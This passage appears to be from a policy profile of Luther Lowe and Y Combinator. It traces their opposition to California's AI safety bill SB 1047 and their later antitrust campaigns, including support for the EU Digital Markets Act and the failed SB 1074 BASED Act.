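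The bill passed the Assembly in August, though 31 of its 80 members voted no or abstained. The Senate then approved the amended version by 30 votes to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Support had been nearly unanimous in May, so opposition had grown over the summer. Lowe then urged Tan to write to Governor Gavin Newsom asking for a veto. Tan sent the letter on 26 September, and Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

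### How much did Lowe affect the veto?

"I like to think we had a big impact on that," Lowe told Bloomberg. Nichole Rocha, a tech policy advocate who followed the bill closely, also considered Y Combinator's campaign particularly influential. She said large technology companies often fight bills, but she had never before seen the startup community join in.

Y Combinator was one of many opponents, however, and several others asked for a veto before it did. A coalition that included the trade group Chamber of Progress had done so by 28 August, according to the group's *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce followed on 6 September with its *Request for Veto* (2024), and the National Venture Capital Association on 12 September with its own *Request for Veto* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, also opposed the bill. So did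 several well-known AI researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, according to Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024).

Meta and Google also opposed the bill. Lowe had spent more than a decade arguing that Google's interests conflicted with those of smaller companies, but on this bill he took the same side as Google. The startups' objections may still have been sincere, but Newsom would have faced heavy pressure from the industry even without them.

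Newsom had also shown doubts before Y Combinator said anything. At an AI symposium in May, he warned that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it regulated too much, The Markup reported.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto only partly match the founders' objections. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not mention startups or Y Combinator. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. He also wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed. This resembles the letter's complaint about the threshold, and Bloomberg noted that founders had raised the bill's inflexibility at Lowe's event.

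But Newsom also argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous as large ones. If so, that would be a reason to regulate some of the companies that Y Combinator wanted to protect. He added that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that "safety protocols must be adopted".

Lowe probably helped widen the opposition, and he gave it sympathetic spokespeople whom Google and Meta could not have supplied. There is no direct evidence that he changed Newsom's decision, and Newsom had enough other reasons and allies to veto the bill without Y Combinator.

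### Positions since 2024

Y Combinator next took a position on AI regulation through the American Innovators Network, a coalition that describes itself as the national voice for Little Tech. The group listed Y Combinator among its six partners, along with Andreessen Horowitz and the AI data company Scale AI. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to include a temporary pause on state AI regulation in a federal budget package. The group backed him in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*. It said that startups with very small budgets could not comply with 50 different sets of state rules, and it promised to mobilise supporters in every state. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the pause from the package.

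The statement does not quote Lowe or Tan. As a partner, Y Combinator presumably accepted the position, but it is unclear whether Lowe helped shape it. The partnership brought together people who had disagreed about the 2024 presidential election. Tan had supported Kamala Harris, as had Lowe in a personal capacity, while Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz had called Donald Trump the best candidate "for little tech".

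The argument about 50 sets of rules is stronger for some AI laws than for others. A startup that sells hiring software might well have to follow a different law on automated decisions in each state where it does business. A law limited to the most expensive models, like SB 1047, would not add to that burden.

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that Newsom signed that September. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and it protects employees who report serious risks. *What They Are Saying*, published by Wiener's office, stressed that the bill created no new liability for harms caused by AI. Y Combinator had criticized SB 1047's liability rules, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, so the new bill removed one of the firm's main objections. It is unclear whether Y Combinator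 or Lowe took a position on SB 53. By 2026 Lowe and Wiener were allies on a competition bill.

Lowe's own views on AI safety are harder to establish than his employer's. In his published remarks about SB 1047, he discusses who opposed the bill and how much the campaign achieved, but not whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Tan was more openly dismissive. When someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, a movement very concerned that AI could cause human extinction, Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things."

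No statement by Lowe from 2026 on catastrophic AI risk or the federal AI bills is readily available. In August 2026 Y Combinator (2026) posted a video about White House technology policy, with chapters titled "Which AI Risks Are Overblown?" and "Regulation Without Creating Incumbent Moats". The titles suggest the firm still worried more about rules that entrench large companies than about the dangers SB 1047 addressed, but they are not evidence of Lowe's own views.

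## Competition policy at Y Combinator and Lowe's present role

Antitrust was simpler for Lowe at Yelp than at Y Combinator. Yelp wanted Google to stop favouring its own reviews and had little to lose from stricter regulators. Startups also want protection from the largest companies, but their investors often make money by selling startups to those same companies. When Lowe took the job, Axios pointed out that many venture capital firms had made back their investments, and often much more, by selling startups to Google, Meta or Amazon. Lowe acknowledged that many of these investors "don't want to bite the hand that feeds them".

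### Selling to the companies you are fighting

Lowe denied that his new job conflicted with his old campaign. He told Axios that even founders who hope to sell are better off with "five companies wanting to buy you".

He is right about prices. A startup with only one possible buyer has to accept that buyer's offer or stay independent, but if two companies are interested, they have to outbid each other. Startups would probably be better off selling in a market with more large technology companies.

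But antitrust enforcement doesn't produce five buyers immediately. If regulators stop Google from buying a startup, the startup loses a bidder now, and rival buyers could take a decade to grow, which is too long for a founder who is running out of money. So Lowe's answer is a poor defence of blocking mergers. It works better for rules about how platforms treat the companies that depend on them, because those rules leave Google free to buy startups.

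Y Combinator has mainly proposed rules of that sort. An infographic in Tan's *The BASED Act Comes for Big Tech* calls breaking up the giants "the wrong fight", on the grounds that it would remove the incentive of a lucrative sale.

Even these rules could lower some sale prices. When a platform buys a startup, it is paying partly for the chance to show the startup's product to its own users ahead of competing products. A ban on self-preferencing would make the startup worth less to the platform. But some startups that a platform would have crowded out might grow large enough to stay independent. It is unclear which effect is bigger.

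### The case in Washington

In March 2025 Y Combinator wrote to the White House in support of the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), and Lowe posted the letter on X. According to TechCrunch's *Y Combinator urges the White House to support Europe's Digital Markets Act*, the firm wanted the Trump administration to back the law openly. That was a lot to ask, since five of the first six companies the European Commission placed under the law were American.

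Tan made the argument to the Senate's antitrust subcommittee on 1 April, five years after Lowe testified there for Yelp. Tan (2025), in *Testimony of Garry Tan*, asked Congress to limit self-preferencing and to make dominant companies open their APIs, which let one company's software use another's. He also wanted major platforms to work with rival services.

His best example was a startup that had built software to detect deepfake phone calls, such as those in which a scammer imitates a relative's voice. Apple does not let outside apps listen to iPhone calls as they happen, so the founders gave up on the product and sold a service to businesses instead. Tan told senators in written answers that, to fix this, Apple would only have to give developers access and publish instructions for using it, not sell off any part of its business.

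The example shows a real drawback, but Apple has a reason for caution, because an app that can listen for fraud can listen for other things. A workable rule would have to specify which apps qualify, and Tan did not address that in his answers. His complaint about Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was weaker. He called Siri an example of self-preferencing because it lagged behind newer AI, but a poor product is not in itself evidence that Apple treats rivals unfairly.

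Other parts of the testimony resemble arguments Lowe had made for Yelp. Tan said that large platforms had all learned from the FTC's failure to act against Google that it was "open season for self-preferencing", and that most traffic starting on Google now ended there. Given his job, Lowe probably helped prepare the testimony, but there is no direct evidence of who drafted it.

Y Combinator also hosted a Little Tech Competition Summit in Washington. Tan names three officials who took part:

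- Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC
- Abigail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division
- Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's executive vice president responsible for competition

In May 2025 Y Combinator filed a brief in the US search monopoly case, arguing that Google's dominance discouraged investment in startups that might challenge it.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires of Google

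In July 2025, Lowe defended the EU's Digital Markets Act in a Financial Times article. The law is close to what he had wanted for Yelp. The European Commission names "gatekeepers", companies that control how other businesses reach their customers, and lists the services on which each must follow the rules. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1074 (Wiener)* (2026), Google Search is on the list, but Microsoft's Bing is not because so few people use it.

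A listed search engine may not rank its owner's services more favourably than similar services from other companies. It must also offer competing search engines, on fair terms, data about what people search for and click on. The ban on favouritism applies without proof that the favouritism weakened competition in general search, which was the difficulty that defeated the American states' claim about specialised search sites.

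In March 2025 the Commission told Google that, in its preliminary view, Google Search was breaking this rule. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission reaches a decision. Later that spring, the Commission issued the first fines under the DMA, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Both companies appealed.

Tan later greatly overstated DMA enforcement when he wrote that the EU had imposed €3.77 billion in DMA fines in 2025. His total included a €2.95 billion fine on Google, which concerned advertising technology and came under ordinary EU competition law.

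People who speak for small technology companies also disagree about the law. Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, discussed it with Graham Dufault, general counsel of the App Association, a trade group. Tews (2025), in *Can Small Tech Survive the Digital Markets Act?*, argued that the law hurts small companies by interfering with how the large platforms manage their marketplaces. A small developer may well benefit from an app store that customers trust, but one who wants to open a competing store needs the platform owner's permission. Shane Gill, co-founder of AltStore, said in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office that his company's alternative app store existed only because EU law had forced Apple to permit it.

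The same problem now affects AI assistants. Bruegel's *How is the Digital Markets Act supporting AI innovation in Europe?* (2026) points out that most people carry one phone, so whoever controls its operating system controls which assistants can compete. Many of Y Combinator's startups build AI products, so access to phones may matter more to them than restaurant listings do.

### An alliance with Wiener

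After Congress let its own ban on self-preferencing lapse, Y Combinator turned to California. On 18 March 2026 Wiener introduced SB 1074, the Blocking Anticompetitive Self-preferencing by Entrenched Dominant platforms (BASED) Act, and announced it with Tan at the firm's San Francisco headquarters. Y Combinator co-sponsored the bill with the advocacy group Economic Security California Action, which set out the bill's purpose in *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026).

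Eighteen months earlier, the firm had helped defeat Wiener's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Tan explained the change by saying SB 1047 had threatened startups with "overzealous regulation", while this time the threat came from trillion-dollar companies rigging the market. He argued, borrowing from FTC commissioner Mark Meador, that concentrated private power can restrict a market much as regulation does.

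Tan's account explains whose interests the firm was defending, but not why it accepted features in SB 1074 that it had criticised in SB 1047. Y Combinator had objected to SB 1047's fixed computing threshold, but SB 1074 also used a fixed threshold, set at $1 trillion. The founders' letter had warned that developers could go to jail under SB 1047. According to the Judiciary Committee, individuals who broke the law under SB 1074 could face one to three years in prison. The simplest explanation is that startups expected to gain from SB 1074 and feared they would lose from SB 1047.

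### What SB 1074 covered

The bill applied to platforms with at least 100 million monthly users in the United States, if the owner's market value was $1 trillion or more. The committee expected it to cover Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. From 2030 private valuations would count as well, so the bill could have covered a very large AI company that wasn't listed on a stock exchange.

The bill banned self-preferencing in general and gave examples. A platform could not manipulate search rankings to favour its own products, or use private data about other companies' sales to develop competing ones. It could not stop outside developers from using phone features available to its own apps. The bill also covered AI summaries and shopping assistants that systematically steered people towards the platform's own products.

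It made an exception for questions with a single factual answer, such as a calculation or the current time. Lowe had made the same distinction in his 2020 Senate testimony. There is no evidence that he wrote the exception, but it closely follows his argument. In its analysis, the committee asked whether Google's restaurant recommendations made people less likely to scroll down to Yelp.

Lowe's part in the campaign is otherwise hard to see. Tan spoke publicly for the firm, and Wiener's office released supporters' statements from several people Lowe knew well but none from Lowe. Kim-Mai Cutler had introduced him to Tan, Jeremy Stoppelman had been his boss at Yelp, and Jonathan Kanter had been one of Yelp's lawyers. The more than 275 supporters also included UpCodes, the startup he had advised on a hostile federal bill, along with Mozilla, the California Teamsters and dozens of other startups.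 Lowe probably recruited some of them.

### The case against the bill

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) made the fullest case against the bill in a letter from business groups, *SB 1074 (Wiener) BASED Act* (2026). It objected that a plaintiff would not have to show any material harm to competition. Instead, the platform would have to prove that its conduct was necessary and that the benefits to competition clearly outweighed the harm "in the same market".

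Those last four words were a weakness. Suppose Apple restricts app developers in order to protect iPhone users from fraud. A court might put the developers and the users in different markets, and then the protection would not count in Apple's favour.

CalChamber also asked how a court would tell ordinary ranking from "manipulating" results, since every search engine has to put something first. The distinction mattered more because the bill let private companies sue for three times their losses, and CalChamber expected rivals to bring weak cases to force settlements. The sponsors wanted private suits so that a startup would not have to persuade a busy prosecutor to take up its complaint.

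Apple told lawmakers that the bill copied the DMA, which it said had stifled innovation, worsened products and created new privacy risks, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls*. Google argued that AI had already brought unprecedented competition. It also said that Europe had only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies, while California had 32 of the top 50 AI companies. Google supported this comparison with a passage by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi about Europe's failure to create giant companies over the previous fifty years. The comparison is weak evidence about the DMA, which the EU adopted only in 2022.

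The supporters replied that courts and regulators had already found much of this conduct unlawful. They cited rulings that Apple had broken California's Unfair Competition Law by stopping app developers from steering customers to other payment methods. CalChamber cited the same litigation to show that existing law was enough. But the litigation took years and addressed only one practice at one company, which is a slow remedy for a startup with a few months of money left.

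### Two votes in April

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 8 to 1 on 14 April, according to Economic Security California Action's *Statement From Teri Olle on the Importance of Protecting Competition* (2026). Six days later the bill reached the privacy committee, where it failed on a 3 to 3 vote.

SB 1074 tied 3–3 but fell two votes short, because a California committee needs a majority of all its members to pass a bill and this one had nine. *Senate Committee Roll Calls* (2026), from the California Senate Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection, shows that Wiener, Jerry McNerney and Eloise Gómez Reyes voted for it. The committee's Democratic chair, Christopher Cabaldon, voted against it with two Republicans. Three other Democrats did not vote, including Thomas Umberg, whose own Judiciary Committee had just approved the bill.

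Lawmakers worried about upending everyday services such as Apple's app store and Google search, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Antitrust Bill Stalls in Committee* (2026). Teri Olle, who had testified for the bill, said in a statement from Economic Security California Action (2026) that "David lost this round to Goliath".

The committee then voted 9 to 0 to allow another vote. Wiener said he planned to revive the proposal, but he does not seem to have done so in 2026. At the end of July, LegiScan's *CA SB1074* (2026) still listed 20 April as the bill's latest date, and the legislative session ended a month later.

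### The bill that did pass

A broader antitrust bill, AB 1776, the COMPETE Act, did become law. California's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act of 1907, covers companies that conspire but generally not one company acting alone. The California Law Revision Commission, a state body that advises the legislature, recommended closing this gap with the same rule for every industry. It decided against singling out technology companies, which gave SB 1074's opponents one of their better arguments.

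AB 1776 followed that recommendation. Early versions allowed private suits, but the Senate removed that provision in the last days of the session. Newsom signed the weakened bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the state attorney general and district attorneys can sue under the new provisions, and they must prove that a company has "substantial market power", according to the law firm Wiley's *California Enacts COMPETE Act, Extending Reach of State Antitrust Enforcement* (2026).

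Some of the bill's biggest supporters considered this a "hollow victory", in the words of CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026). The American Economic Liberties Project's *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* (2026) complained that Californians had almost no way to use the new law. That complaint is fair from a startup's point of view, but a determined attorney general could still use the law against a company such as Google. The act does not ban self-preferencing by name, so the state would have to show that the practice amounted to monopolisation.

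### Lowe's present role

Y Combinator's *People* page listed Lowe as Head of Public Policy in May 2026. He was the only person under "Policy", compared with 13 under "Legal", so most of the firm's policy work probably involves him, though it may also use outside lobbyists.

Lowe's speaker page for CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas, says he represents more than 11,000 founders from Y Combinator's community on AI and competition policy. This describes his job and does not mean the founders have all endorsed his positions. His CES panel, "Is Big Always Bad", was about whether blocking mergers helps or hurts small businesses, an issue Axios had also raised when Y Combinator hired him.

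Press coverage of SB 1074 focused on Tan and Wiener. Semafor, for example, named Tan as one of the technology figures backing the bill and interviewed Wiener about the new coalition. When Lowe was at Yelp, reporters writing about a campaign against Google usually went to him for comment.
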